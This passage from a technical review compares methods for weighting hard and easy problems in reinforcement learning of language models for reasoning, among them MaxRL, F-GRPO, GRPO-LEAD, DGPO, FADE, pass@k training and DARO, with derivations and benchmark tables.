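With this objective, doubling a pass rate is always worth the same, whether it goes from 1% to 2% or from 40% to 80%. If the objective is the plain average pass rate, the second improvement is worth forty times as much. The sum of the logarithms over all problems is the logarithm of the probability that the model solves every problem with one attempt at each. A model that never solves one of the problems therefore scores minus infinity, however well it does on the others.

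Ordinary supervised training also maximizes a logarithm, that of the probability the model gives to the right answer. Statisticians call this maximum likelihood. In *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), it is the starting point for a method called MaxRL. The chance that k attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k, so the logarithm can be expanded into a series of such chances:

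$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k}, \qquad \nabla\log p = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k$$

Training on the average pass rate keeps only the first term, pass@1. The later terms matter most when p is small. We can't estimate all of them from a finite group, but Tajwar and colleagues prove that averaging ∇ log π over only the correct attempts in a group of N gives, on average, exactly the first N terms. The version they recommend also subtracts the group mean and skips all-failed groups, which leaves N − 1 terms. Its advantages in a mixed group are (r − q)/q, the same as Linear-R's. The two methods differ only when every attempt fails, in which case MaxRL ignores the group and Linear-R gives each attempt an advantage of −1.

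The number of attempts per problem, N, therefore affects what MaxRL maximizes as well as how noisy its updates are. If we count the groups it skips, a problem with pass rate p has an effective weight of (1 − p)(1 − (1 − p)^(N−1)). At a pass rate of 1%, this is 0.07 with groups of eight, 0.14 with sixteen and 0.71 with 128, while the large-group formula, 1 − p, gives 0.99. With groups of eight, such a problem has about 14% of the weight of one solved half the time. That is more than the roughly 6% it has under GRPO, but the large-group formula would give it about twice the weight of the half-solved problem. Any scheme that acts only on mixed groups has this limitation, because very hard problems rarely produce a mixed group when there are few attempts.

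F-GRPO with γ = 0.5, the setting Plyusov and colleagues recommend trying first, is closely related to both methods. In large groups its effective weight is √p(1 − p), which is Linear-R's weight multiplied by √p. It similarly reduces the weight of easy problems, but the factor √p stops it from favoring the hardest ones.

Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on image classification, where supervised training provides an exact comparison. Standard reinforcement learning made little progress from a low starting accuracy, even with many guesses per image, while MaxRL came close to supervised training as the number of guesses grew. They then trained two open base models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, on about 50,000 mathematics problems with sixteen attempts at each. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on pass@1 on all four benchmarks. On pass@k, it beat both GRPO and the base model in seven of the eight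 combinations of model and benchmark. Models trained with MaxRL also solved a larger share of the training problems at least once in sixteen attempts, which is more direct evidence that the method helps with hard problems.

Tajwar and colleagues claim that MaxRL makes sampling up to 20 times as efficient as GRPO does. They compared how many attempts each trained model needs to reach the same pass@k, and the ratios ranged from 2.3 to 19.2. The comparison assumes a perfect checker to pick out the correct attempt, so it applies to tasks like formal proofs but not to a user who wants one good answer. MaxRL can also improve more slowly at first. When they trained a 360-million-parameter model on grade-school word problems, GRPO reached its best pass@1 after about 10 passes through the data. MaxRL took about 30 passes to overtake it, but ended higher.

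### Which models benefit

Heckel and colleagues compared Linear-R with GRPO, with the undivided rule, and with three weightings of their own design:

| Weighting | Effective weight | At p = 1/8 | At p = 1/2 | At p = 7/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sqrt-R | √(1 − p) | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Plateau-R | 1/2 below p = 1/2, then as in GRPO | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Uniform-R | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On the countdown puzzles described earlier, mixed with multiplication tasks, Qwen2.5-3B reached a pass@1 of about 0.74 in the first 150 to 200 steps with every weighting. It then stopped improving with GRPO, the undivided rule and Uniform-R, but continued to about 0.80 with Linear-R, Plateau-R and Sqrt-R. GRPO gave little weight to the many training problems that still had very low pass rates. Heckel and colleagues ran Linear-R three times with similar results, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

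Uniform-R's result suggests that giving hard problems as much weight as half-solved ones isn't enough, and that they also need more weight than easy ones. Plateau-R and Uniform-R both weight hard and half-solved problems equally, but only Plateau-R gives easy problems less weight, and only Plateau-R did better than GRPO. However, Plateau-R did worse when Heckel and colleagues made it ignore all-failed groups, so the treatment of these groups complicates the comparison.

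The advantage was smaller on grade-school word problems. Llama-3.1-8B, another base model, started at 1.3%, and Plateau-R finished slightly ahead of GRPO.

The choice of weighting made no notable difference for models that other training had already taught to reason. On competition problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rose from 0.38 to between 0.53 and 0.56 with every weighting. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning rose from about 0.3 to about 0.5, with little difference between methods. By step 90 of the Llama run, almost no problems had pass rates that were low but above zero, so the extra weight applied to few problems, which may explain the similar results.

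Heckel and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for this pattern. In their idealized model, they look for the slope h′(p) that raises a problem's pass rate to a target fastest, with a limit on the slope's total over the range. If they measure time in updates, the best slope is GRPO's, 1/√(p(1 − p)). But finding one success takes about 1/p attempts, so hard problems need many. If they include these attempts in the time, the best slope is Sqrt-R's, 1/(p√(1 − p)). The theory therefore supports extra weight for hard problems mainly when a model starts with very low pass rates. However, it treats each problem separately, so it can't show whether progress on one problem helps or hurts another.

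The objective alone doesn't determine how well training works. Averaging the update over only the correct attempts also maximizes log p in large groups, but it did much worse on the number puzzles than Linear-R, which pushes the model away from wrong attempts as well.

### GRPO-LEAD

Zhang and Zuo (2025), in *GRPO-LEAD*, combine a difficulty weight with two changes to the reward. The weight is a logistic curve, which falls from one level to another as the success rate rises:

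$$w(q) = 0.4 + \frac{1.1}{1 + e^{10(q - 0.75)}}$$

GRPO-LEAD multiplies positive advantages by w(q) and negative ones by w(1 − q). When one attempt in eight succeeds, it multiplies the correct attempt's advantage by 1.50 and the wrong attempts' advantages by 0.65. When seven in eight succeed, the factors are 0.65 for the correct attempts and 1.50 for the wrong one. When half succeed, both factors are 1.42.

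Zhang and Zuo's description of this as amplifying the learning signal from hard problems is only partly true. Leaving aside the changes to the reward, the average size of the advantages is 0.71 at a success rate of 1/8 and 1.42 at 1/2. The hard problem therefore has 50% of the medium one's weight, less than the 66% it has under plain GRPO. Like HA-DW, the method emphasizes correct attempts at hard problems and wrong attempts at easy ones.

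GRPO-LEAD gives a correct attempt a reward of e^(−0.05z), where z is the number of standard deviations by which it is longer than the average correct attempt in its group. A correct attempt one standard deviation longer than average gets 0.95, and one that is one standard deviation shorter gets 1.05. These differences are small compared with the difference in reward between right and wrong attempts. But when every attempt in a group is correct, they are the only differences, and GRPO's normalization scales them up to the size of ordinary advantages. GRPO-LEAD therefore uses these groups, which plain GRPO ignores, to train the model to be brief.

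A wrong attempt gets −1 instead of 0. Zhang and Zuo argue that this discourages guessing, because the expected reward is positive only if the attempt is more likely right than wrong. But with just two possible rewards, GRPO's normalization gives 1 and −1 the same advantages as 1 and 0. The penalty has an effect only because correct attempts get different rewards depending on their length. It doubles the gap between right and wrong, so those length-based differences affect the advantages about half as much.

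The experiments fit this explanation. Zhang and Zuo trained a 7-billion-parameter model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and added the components one at a time:

| Training | AIME 2024 pass@1 | Average tokens | AIME 2025 pass@1 | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 43.1% | 6,990 | 29.2% | 7,113 |
| GRPO with length term | 43.8% | 5,275 | 30.8% | 5,210 |
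| Difficulty weight added | 45.8% | 5,323 | 32.5% | 5,437 |
| Penalty added | 47.0% | 6,104 | 34.5% | 6,308 |

Adding the penalty made responses about 800 to 900 tokens longer, which is consistent with it weakening the pressure to be brief. Some or all of the gain in accuracy may come from having more tokens to reason with.

The difficulty weight added 2.0 points on one contest and 1.7 on the other. Each contest has only 30 problems, so a two-point gain means solving about half a problem more. The table has no row for plain GRPO, and Zhang and Zuo tested the weight only on top of the length term. They lacked the computing power to search for good settings, so a different curve might work better or worse.

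They also trained a 14-billion-parameter model, which scored 65.0% and 53.9% on the two contests. Light-R1-14B-DS, a competitor built from the same starting model, scored 64.1% and 50.5%. But their model was also trained on about 13,000 worked solutions from another model, and later training focused on problems their model still got wrong, so the comparison is only weak evidence about the effect of the weight itself.

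### MathForge: weighting and harder questions

In *Harder Is Better*, Dai, Ji and colleagues (2026) change the training problems as well as their weights. Their method, MathForge, combines an algorithm called DGPO with a procedure for rewriting questions.

DGPO first makes all mixed groups count equally. It divides each advantage by the mean absolute deviation of the rewards, the average distance from the group mean, instead of the standard deviation. For 0/1 rewards, this distance is 2q(1 − q), so the effective weight becomes

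$$\frac{q(1-q)}{2q(1-q)} = \frac{1}{2}$$

at every success rate between 0 and 1. With one success in eight, the correct attempt gets +4 and each wrong one −0.57. This is Uniform-R's weighting at half the size. DGPO then multiplies each group's advantages by a weight proportional to e^(−q/T), scaled so that the average over the mixed groups in the batch is 1. The temperature T controls how strongly training favors hard problems. If T is 1, for example, a problem with one success in eight counts 1.45 times as much as a half-solved one and 2.12 times as much as one with seven successes.

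To make the questions harder, Dai and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 model rewrite them in three ways. One version adds an irrelevant story, another restates the question using an invented mathematical term, and the third replaces a number with a smaller problem that must be solved first. Each rewrite must keep the original answer because the checker compares attempts against it. If a rewrite accidentally changes the answer, correct attempts are marked wrong, so the question looks hard and DGPO may give it extra weight.

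Dai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, on a standard set of competition problems and reported average scores on six benchmarks:

| Training | Original questions only | With rewritten questions |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.61 | 41.04 |
| DGPO | 39.79 | 42.17 |

DGPO added 2.18 points with the original training questions but only 1.13 once the rewritten ones were included. Adding the rewritten questions raised scores more, by 3.43 points with GRPO, but it also made the training set larger and more varied, so their greater difficulty may not explain the gain.

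### Comparing the results

The 1.2-point gap between F-GRPO and DGPO doesn't show that DGPO is better, even though both scores are averages over the same six benchmarks. Plyusov and colleagues report 38.6 for F-GRPO and 37.3 for their GRPO baseline, while Dai and colleagues report 39.8 for DGPO and 37.6 for theirs. The similar baselines are a coincidence, because the runs began with different models, one scoring 10.9 and the other 22.0 before training, and used different training problems.

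Comparisons within a single paper are more reliable, and some cover methods from the other papers under different names. Heckel and colleagues tested a weighting inspired by how Kimi K1.5's developers chose training problems. Its advantage is (r − q)√((1 − q)/q), which is algebraically equal to F-GRPO's with γ = 1. On the number puzzles, this weighting did worse than Linear-R, Plateau-R and Sqrt-R, but those three also used all-failed groups and it did not. Uniform-R, which matches DGPO's first step on mixed groups, did no better than GRPO on the same puzzles. DGPO's gain may therefore depend on its second step, which favors hard problems, but the puzzles are too different from competition mathematics to settle this.

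Two of the papers trained the same model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and both found that extra weight on hard problems made little or no difference to pass@1. In Plyusov and colleagues' experiment, adding focal weighting to GRPO left average pass@1 at 23.0 but raised pass@256 from 59.9 to 63.4. Heckel and colleagues measured only pass@1, so their finding that weighting doesn't help tuned models may not hold when a user can sample many attempts.

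Differences in step size affect nearly all these comparisons. Each weighting changes the average size of the updates as well as their distribution among problems, and the best learning rate may change too. Heckel and colleagues tried several learning rates in some of their experiments. Only Plyusov and colleagues report a run designed to separate the effect of update size from the effect of distribution, and in that run the smaller steps accounted for most of the gain in pass@256.

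## How much emphasis on hard problems and failures is too much

Some schemes that give hard problems more weight do better than GRPO, but the experiments so far don't show how much extra weight to give them. In *Don't Let Gains FADE*, a study from Meta and the French research institute Inria, Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) compared about ten ways of setting the advantage. They conclude that training should favor hard problems early and medium ones later. They also found that training can go wrong if it puts too much emphasis on either making correct attempts more probable or making wrong ones less probable.

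### The two parts of an update

With rewards of 0 or 1, Decugis and colleagues write the update for a problem as

$$m_S\,u_+ - m_F\,u_-$$

As before, u₊ and u₋ are the directions that make the correct and the wrong attempts more probable, respectively. The number m_S is the share of attempts that are correct times the advantage each one gets, and m_F is the same product for the wrong attempts, with the minus sign dropped. Suppose one attempt in eight is correct and GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The correct attempt then has an advantage of 7/8 and each wrong one has −1/8, so m_S and m_F are both 7/64, or about 0.109. They stay equal in any method that multiplies all the advantages in a mixed group by the same factor, as F-GRPO and Linear-R do.

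Methods can differ in how the two numbers change with the pass rate, whether they are equal, and how large they are overall. Many methods change all three at once. One earlier method for raising pass@8 gives credit to a correct attempt only if it is the sole success among eight, and ignores wrong attempts. This favors hard problems, removes the push away from failures, and makes the updates much smaller. The method scored 33.8% on a programming test, against 37.4% for undivided GRPO, but we can't tell from these scores which change was responsible.

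### A dial for difficulty

To vary only the emphasis on hard problems, Decugis and colleagues use a family of weights called Power-α. If q is the group's success rate, the advantage of attempt i is

$$A_i = (1-q)^{\alpha-1}(r_i - q)$$

In large groups, m_S and m_F then both equal p(1 − p)^α. The slope of this function is (1 − p)^(α−1) × (1 − (1 + α)p), which is zero at p = 1/(1 + α), so that is where the weight peaks. Setting α to 1 gives undivided GRPO. The table shows each problem's weight as a percentage of the weight of a half-solved problem:

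| α | Pass rate with the most weight | Weight at p = 1% | Weight at p = 1/8 | Weight at p = 7/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 4% | 44% | 44% |
| 2 | 1/3 | 8% | 77% | 11% |
| 3 | 1/4 | 16% | 134% | 3% |

Raising α takes weight away from easy problems much faster than it adds weight to nearly impossible ones. Even with α = 3, a problem with a 1% pass rate gets less than a sixth of the weight of one with a 50% pass rate.

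The exponent also has a concrete interpretation. Suppose that whenever the model fails a problem, it tries again from exactly the same prompt, and training applies undivided GRPO to the new attempts. The pass rate is still p, because the model has learned nothing new in between, so the retry round has a weight of p(1 − p) whenever it takes place. It takes place only after a failure, with probability 1 − p. On average it therefore contributes

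$$(1-p)\times p(1-p) = p(1-p)^2$$

which is the weight for α = 2.

This equivalence covers only the retry round. If training also uses the first round, the total weight is p(1 − p)(2 − p), which peaks at a pass rate of about 0.42. A problem with a pass rate of 1/8 then gets 55% of the weight of one with a pass rate of 1/2, which is between the values for α = 1 and α = 2. The equivalence also requires that a single failed attempt trigger the retry. If the model retried only after eight failures in a row, the second round would happen with probability (1 − p)^8 and favor hard problems far more. If the retry came with feedback or a hint, the pass rate would change and the equivalence would no longer hold.

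### Signal, noise and the number of problems that count

Updates from hard problems are noisy because they depend on few successes. A group of G attempts contains about Gp correct ones, so the variance of their average direction is proportional to 1/(Gp). For the wrong attempts it is proportional to 1/(G(1 − p)). If the two averages are about equally variable per attempt, the variance of their difference is proportional to

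$$\frac{1}{Gp} + \frac{1}{G(1-p)} = \frac{1}{G\,p(1-p)}$$

At a pass rate of 1/8 this is 2.3 times as large as at 1/2, and at 1% it is 25 times as large.

If updates from all problems were equally informative, the best weight would be inversely proportional to this variance. That weight is p(1 − p), or α = 1. A higher α makes sense only if updates on hard problems teach the model more, or carry more signal. The weight for α = 3 is the weight for α = 1 multiplied by (1 − p)², so the signal would have to grow in proportion to (1 − p)². When the average pass rate is 50%, Decugis and colleagues calculate that α = 3 is worthwhile only if problems with a 25% pass rate carry at least 2.25 times as much signal as those with a 50% pass rate. Problems with a 10% pass rate must carry 3.2 times as much. With small groups, these requirements fall by up to 30%.

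Emphasis on hard problems also reduces the number of problems that effectively contribute to an update. Statisticians measure this with Kish's effective sample size, the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For example, 100 problems split evenly among pass rates of 1/8, 1/2 and 7/8 count as 85 equally weighted problems with α = 1 and as 67 with α = 3. If the model improves until 80 problems have a pass rate of 7/8 and ten remain at each of the lower rates, the effective number is 90 with α = 1. With α = 3 it is only 23, because most of the batch hardly affects the update.

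Finally, the weight is uncertain because training estimates the pass rate from a small group of attempts. Accounting for this, Decugis and colleagues find that a signal that falls moderately as problems get easier would justify an α of only about 1.2 to 1.3 with groups of 8 to 16. Even if the signal fell by a factor of seven between the hardest and easiest problems, the best α would be about 1.7. But they don't know how the signal varies in practice, so their analysis can't determine the best α for a real model.

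### Different results at 7 and 32 billion parameters

Decugis and colleagues trained two models on 25,000 competitive programming problems. One was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had first learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and the other was Meta's Code World Model, with 32 billion parameters. They tested both on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent programming problems, and on the AIME, although neither model practiced mathematics during this training. The scores are percentages:

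| Test | 7B, α = 1 | 7B, α = 2 | 32B, α = 1 | 32B, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench, pass@1 | 37.4 | 40.3 | 62.0 | 61.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, pass@100 | 62.5 | 66.0 | 83.7 | 82.9 |
| AIME 2024, pass@1 | 37.9 | 41.8 | 58.4 | 41.2 |

The smaller model did better with α = 2. The larger model's programming scores were nearly the same with both values, and on an older version of LiveCodeBench they were slightly higher with α = 2. But in mathematics, α = 2 lowered the larger model's score by 17 points on the 2024 AIME and 19 on the 2025 contest. Decugis and colleagues suggest that smaller models have more to learn from hard problems.

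The experiment can't confirm this, because size wasn't the only difference between the models. The 7-billion-parameter model began by solving about 30% of its training problems. The larger model began at about 50%, after the researchers had removed easy problems from its training set, and it could write longer answers. The reported error margins come from resampling answers, so they don't show how much the results would change if training were repeated. The smaller model's best checkpoint also came after 50,000 steps with α = 2, compared with 20,000 with α = 1. Power-α produces smaller updates, and the F-GRPO experiments showed that smaller updates alone can raise pass@k.

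Decugis and colleagues tried different values of α on the smaller model and got the best pass@1 and pass@100 when the weight peaked at a pass rate between 0.3 and 0.5. The peak falls in this range when α is 1 or 2, but not when it is 3.

### Too much push toward successes

Decugis and colleagues study the other balance by keeping m_S at p(1 − p) and dividing m_F by a constant δ. Setting δ to 2 halves the push away from failures, and setting δ to 0.5 doubles it.

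When the push toward successes was stronger, the model's entropy collapsed. Correct attempts resemble one another more than wrong ones do, so reinforcing them concentrates probability on a narrow set of responses. Entropy after a fixed number of steps closely followed the ratio

$$\frac{m_S\,p}{m_F\,(1-p)}$$

Entropy was lower when this ratio was higher. The ratio also rises with the pass rate p. When m_S and m_F are equal, it goes from 0.43 at p = 0.3 to 1 at p = 0.5. A balanced method can therefore lose entropy just because the model improves.

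In the experiments, a stronger push toward successes lowered entropy, as the paper's text claims. The paper's formula for the change in entropy, as printed, implies the opposite, so the evidence for the claim comes from the measurements. Among the methods compared, entropy was not correlated with pass@100 or with the speed of learning.

### Too much push away from failures

With a δ below 1, entropy stayed high and the model improved quickly at first, but its later gains were less reliable. To find out why, Decugis and colleagues subtracted the model's weights before reinforcement learning from its weights afterward. They examined the change in the output head, the final layer that turns the model's internal state into a score for each possible next token, and measured how much of that change was rank-1, meaning that it lay along a single direction.

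In the 7-billion-parameter model, this share was 78% to 96% with a strong push away from failures and about 62% with balanced methods. The share was high for every method after 500 steps, but the balanced methods later spread their changes over more directions. With the strong push away from failures, around 90% of the total change in the model was in the output head, compared with less than 10% for balanced methods.

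This happens because wrong attempts differ in many ways. When training adds up their contributions, the differences tend to cancel, leaving only what the attempts share. Here the shared direction lowered the scores of more than 99.9% of the vocabulary, including tokens in Chinese, Russian, Thai and Arabic. Avoiding such tokens helps a model write code, but it doesn't teach the model to solve problems. In another test, Decugis and colleagues periodically moved the last four layers back toward their original weights. These resets erased most of the gains from training with δ = 0.5 but improved the results of balanced GRPO.

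The effect on scores was smaller than the effect on weights. On LiveCodeBench, δ = 0.5 reduced pass@1 from 37.4 to 35.7 and pass@100 from 62.5 to 60.5. On the 2024 AIME, pass@100 fell from 81.4 to 79.2, but pass@1 rose from 37.9 to 43.1. These results fit a loss of variety better than a general loss of ability outside programming. The weight changes were also less concentrated in the 32-billion-parameter model, where 46% of the output head's change lay in one direction with δ = 0.8, compared with 2% for balanced GRPO.

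### FADE's schedule

Focal Advantage with Dynamic Entropy (FADE) adjusts both α and δ during training. At each step it does the following:

1. The model attempts a batch of problems, and the checker scores the attempts.
2. FADE updates running averages of the success rate, p̂, and of the model's entropy, Ĥ.
3. It sets α to 3(1 − p̂)/(2p̂), but never below 1 or above 3.
4. It sets δ to 1 + Ĥ − H\*, but never below 0.3 or above 1. H\* is a target entropy, and half the starting entropy worked best.
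5. It computes the Power-α advantages and divides those of the wrong attempts by δ.

The value of α stays at 3 until the average success rate reaches one third, then falls to 1.5 at 50% and to 1 at 60%. The push away from failures stays at its normal strength until entropy drops below the target and then grows as entropy falls further.

The table shows the resulting advantages early in training, with a success rate of 30% and high entropy, and later, with a success rate of 50% and entropy 0.4 below the target:

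| Stage | α | δ | One success in eight: correct, wrong | Four successes in eight: correct, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 3 | 1 | +0.67, −0.10 | +0.13, −0.13 |
| Later | 1.5 | 0.6 | +0.82, −0.19 | +0.35, −0.59 |

Measured by the average size of the advantages, the harder problem counts 1.34 times as much as the half-solved one early on, but only 0.58 times as much later.

FADE's published pseudocode gives the newest batch 98% of the weight in both running averages, which would leave them almost unsmoothed. The weights on the new batch and the previous average may have been swapped, which is worth checking before implementing FADE.

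With FADE, the 7-billion-parameter model reached a pass@1 of 40.7 and a pass@100 of 68.2 on LiveCodeBench. These scores are 0.4 and 2.2 points higher than with a fixed α of 2, though the pass@1 gain is within the error margin. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 63.1 and 85.3, which is 1.1 and 1.6 points higher than with undivided GRPO. Removing the δ adjustment led to entropy collapse, and removing the α adjustment reduced variety. Changing both on a fixed schedule also lowered pass@10 and pass@100.

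Decugis and colleagues emphasize FADE's speed. With FADE, the smaller model's pass@1 peaked 20,000 steps sooner than with the best fixed method (α = 2), and the larger model's peaked 2,000 steps sooner. Undivided GRPO peaked sooner than FADE in both models, but at a lower pass@1.

A simpler fixed method also did about as well as FADE on some tests. Like HA-DW and GRPO-LEAD, it reinforces successes mostly on hard problems and penalizes failures mostly on easy ones. The larger model scored 70.3 on the 2024 AIME and 58.7 on the 2025 AIME with this method, compared with 64.6 and 52.7 with FADE.

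FADE's success also complicates the explanation that harm comes from weight changes concentrating in one direction. In the 7-billion-parameter run with a target entropy of 1.0, the setting used for the scores above, 88% of the change in the output head's weights eventually lay in one direction. This concentration may do little harm if it comes late in training, or it may be a side effect of whatever causes the harm.

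The study covers only programming and mathematics problems that the model answers in one turn, with a reward of 0 or 1 at the end of each attempt. Decugis and colleagues leave open how the schedule would work with rewards for individual steps, with tasks that give feedback along the way, or with too few attempts per problem to estimate the success rate well.

### Training on pass@k

Another way to decide how much hard problems should count is to train for the score the developer cares about. If users can sample k answers and check them, that score is pass@k. Its slope is

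$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

Multiplying this by the gradient of the pass rate, p(1 − p)(u₊ − u₋), gives an effective weight of kp(1 − p)^k. Apart from the factor k, this is Power-α with α = k. For pass@8, the weight peaks at a pass rate of 1/9, and a problem solved once in eight attempts gets 22 times as much weight as one solved half the time. This is because a problem solved half the time already has a pass@8 above 99%, so raising its pass rate further adds almost nothing to pass@8.

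Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models*, use a milder version. They form sets of k attempts from the group and give a set a reward of 1 if it contains at least one correct answer. They then normalize these rewards as GRPO does and pass the result on to the attempts in each set. Averaging over all possible sets removes the need to draw them at random. If R is the share of sets that contain a success, each correct attempt gets an advantage of

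$$A_+ = \sqrt{\frac{1-R}{R}}$$

and the wrong attempts share an equal negative total.

With eight attempts and k = 4, a single success gives R = 0.5, so the correct attempt gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong one gets −0.14. With four successes, R is 69/70 and the advantages shrink to ±0.12. With five or more, every set of four contains a success, so the group has no effect. Plain GRPO gives each correct attempt +2.65 in the first case and +1 in the second.

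Dividing by the standard deviation weakens the preference for hard problems. With k = 8 and a large group, a problem with a pass rate of 1/8 counts 2.9 times as much as one with a pass rate of 1/2, compared with 22 times without the division. With 32 attempts per problem, the emphasis peaks at a pass rate of 25% for k = 4 and about 13% for k = 8.

Chen and colleagues, who worked at ByteDance and Renmin University of China, tested the method on logic puzzles with two Qwen2.5 models, and on problems with images using Seed1.5-VL-Small, a ByteDance model. Each cell gives pass@1 and then pass@k:

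| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B | Seed1.5-VL-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7 / 10.1 | 10.9 / 21.6 | 62.9 / 76.4 |
| Pass@1 | 12.9 / 21.3 | 45.2 / 56.0 | 63.7 / 78.9 |
| Pass@k | 17.9 / 29.8 | 44.5 / 57.4 | 63.0 / 80.0 |
| Pass@k, then pass@1 | 30.8 / 40.6 | 46.8 / 57.9 | 64.4 / 80.7 |

Chen and colleagues say that pass@k training doesn't harm pass@1. This is true compared with the untrained models, but for two of the three, ordinary pass@1 training gave a slightly higher pass@1 than pass@k training did. Training on pass@k first and pass@1 afterward gave the best scores for all three, though the extra training may explain part of the gain. For the 7-billion-parameter model, much of the second-stage improvement came from one type of puzzle, cryptography, where pass@1 rose from 14.0% to 96.9%.

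Moving the peak to a pass rate of 1/32 put even more emphasis on hard problems. Pass@k rose faster early in training, but pass@1 improved more slowly. Mixing the ordinary and pass@k advantages worked better than pass@k training on both pass@1 and pass@k. The mixture mostly uses the ordinary advantage when the group's success rate is low and the pass@k advantage when it is high, which keeps a strong signal on hard problems while still reducing the weight of easy ones.

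### How pass@k can rise while pass@1 falls

For any single problem, pass@1 and pass@k rise and fall together, so one can improve while the other worsens only when they are averaged over many problems. In *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) attribute this conflict to the model using the same parameters for every problem, since an update that helps with one problem can make the model worse at another.

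Suppose a model has a 90% pass rate on each of nine easy problems and a 5% pass rate on one hard problem. An update raises the rate on the hard problem to 7% but lowers the rate on each easy problem to 89%. Average pass@1 falls by 0.7 points, so training on pass@1 would favor the reverse update. But pass@8 rises from 34% to 44% on the hard problem and stays at almost exactly 100% on the easy ones. Average pass@8 therefore rises by about one point, and training on it would favor the original update.

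Barakat and colleagues give each problem an agreement score, a(x). It is positive if improving that problem tends to raise average pass@1, and negative if it tends to lower it. Formally, it is the inner product of the problem's own gradient with the gradient of average pass@1. The inner product of the two overall gradients is then

$$\langle \nabla \text{pass@}k,\ \nabla \text{pass@}1\rangle = \mathrm{average\ of\ } k(1-p)^{k-1}\,a(x)$$

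If the weighted agreement is negative, a small enough step that raises pass@k will lower pass@1. Because the weights are never negative, this happens only when problems with negative agreement outweigh the rest. If those problems have the lowest pass rates, a large enough k will always make pass@k and pass@1 conflict. If the hard problems have positive agreement, emphasizing them does not create a conflict.

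Barakat and colleagues tested this in practice by training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct for pass@8 on competition mathematics. They repeated the run five times with different random samples of 2,000 problems. Over 500 steps, average pass@8 rose from 83.8% to 85.5%, while pass@1 fell from 70.1% to 67.7%. The cosine between the two gradients, which is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they are opposed, fell from +0.03 to −0.25. They don't report matching runs trained for pass@1, so other effects of the training could have contributed to the decline in pass@1, but the gradients fit their explanation.

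These results don't necessarily contradict those of Chen and colleagues. The Qwen models in the puzzle experiments started with a pass@1 of 11% or less, so they had few easy problems to get worse at, while the mathematics model already solved most of its test problems. Chen and colleagues' normalization also puts much less extra weight on hard problems. Pass@1 is probably most at risk when a model already solves most of its problems and training strongly favors the rest.

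### Learning the weights during training

The schemes so far decide in advance how the weight depends on the pass rate or on other measurements. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *DARO*, let training adjust the weights itself. Their method, Difficulty-Aware Reweighting Policy Optimization, sorts mixed groups by their number of correct attempts. With eight attempts per problem there are seven categories, from one success to seven, and each has its own weight w. If L is the average loss in a category, the total loss that training minimizes is

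$$\sum \left(w L - \ln w\right)$$

The logarithm keeps the weights from shrinking to zero. For a positive loss L, the slope L − 1/w is zero at the best weight, so w = 1/L. Every category then contributes wL = 1. Categories with larger losses get less weight, and the weights change as the losses do.

Zhou and colleagues trained three small models for 300 steps on mathematics problems and compared average scores on seven benchmarks:

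| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 39.6 | 49.4 | 18.7 |
| DAPO | 40.1 | 48.4 | 20.3 |
| DARO | 40.6 | 50.8 | 21.4 |

DARO beat GRPO by 1.0, 1.4 and 2.7 points. DAPO is the closer comparison because, like DARO, it replaces groups that aren't mixed. The learned weights added 0.5, 2.4 and 1.1 points over DAPO. Some individual scores fell, including the smallest model's on the 2025 AIME, from 7.3 with GRPO to 5.7 with DARO. Zhou and colleagues note that they haven't tested larger models or tasks outside mathematics.

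DARO still requires every category to contribute the same loss, a choice made in advance. A category's loss is also a poor measure of how much its problems change the model. The advantages in each group add up to zero, so just before an update the loss depends mainly on whether the wrong attempts are longer than the correct ones. Zhou and colleagues' own approximation of the loss multiplies √(p(1 − p)) by a difference in length. If correct and wrong attempts in a category have similar lengths, its loss is small, so DARO gives it a large weight even if its problems already have a strong effect on training.

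## Choosing hard problems to train on

A weight takes effect only after the model has attempted a problem and the checker has marked the attempts, so a problem the model always solves still uses eight or sixteen attempts, even if its weight turns out to be zero. Developers can avoid this waste by choosing which problems the model attempts, which changes how much computing time each problem gets as well as how much it counts. But this can also use computing time on problems the model can't solve at all.

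### Sampling compared with weighting

The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained Kimi K1.5, its 2025 reasoning model, on problems sampled in proportion to the model's failure rate, 1 − p, where p is its pass rate on the problem. Suppose three problems have pass rates of 1/8, 1/2 and 7/8. Their failure rates add up to 1.5, so the model attempts the hard problem 58% of the time, the medium one 33% and the easy one 8%.

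On average, this does the same as sampling evenly and multiplying each group's advantages by 1 − p. If g(x) is the average update from one group of attempts at problem x, and there are M problems, then

$$\sum_x \frac{1-p_x}{\sum_z (1-p_z)}\,g(x) \;=\; \frac{1}{\text{average failure rate}}\times\frac{1}{M}\sum_x (1-p_x)\,g(x)$$

The left side is the average update with sampling, and the sum on the right is the average update with weighting. The constant between them acts like a higher learning rate. With either method, the factor 1 − p multiplies the weight from the advantage formula. With GRPO, the combined weight is (1 − p)√(p(1 − p)), the same as in F-GRPO with γ = 1, and it is largest for problems with a pass rate of 25%.

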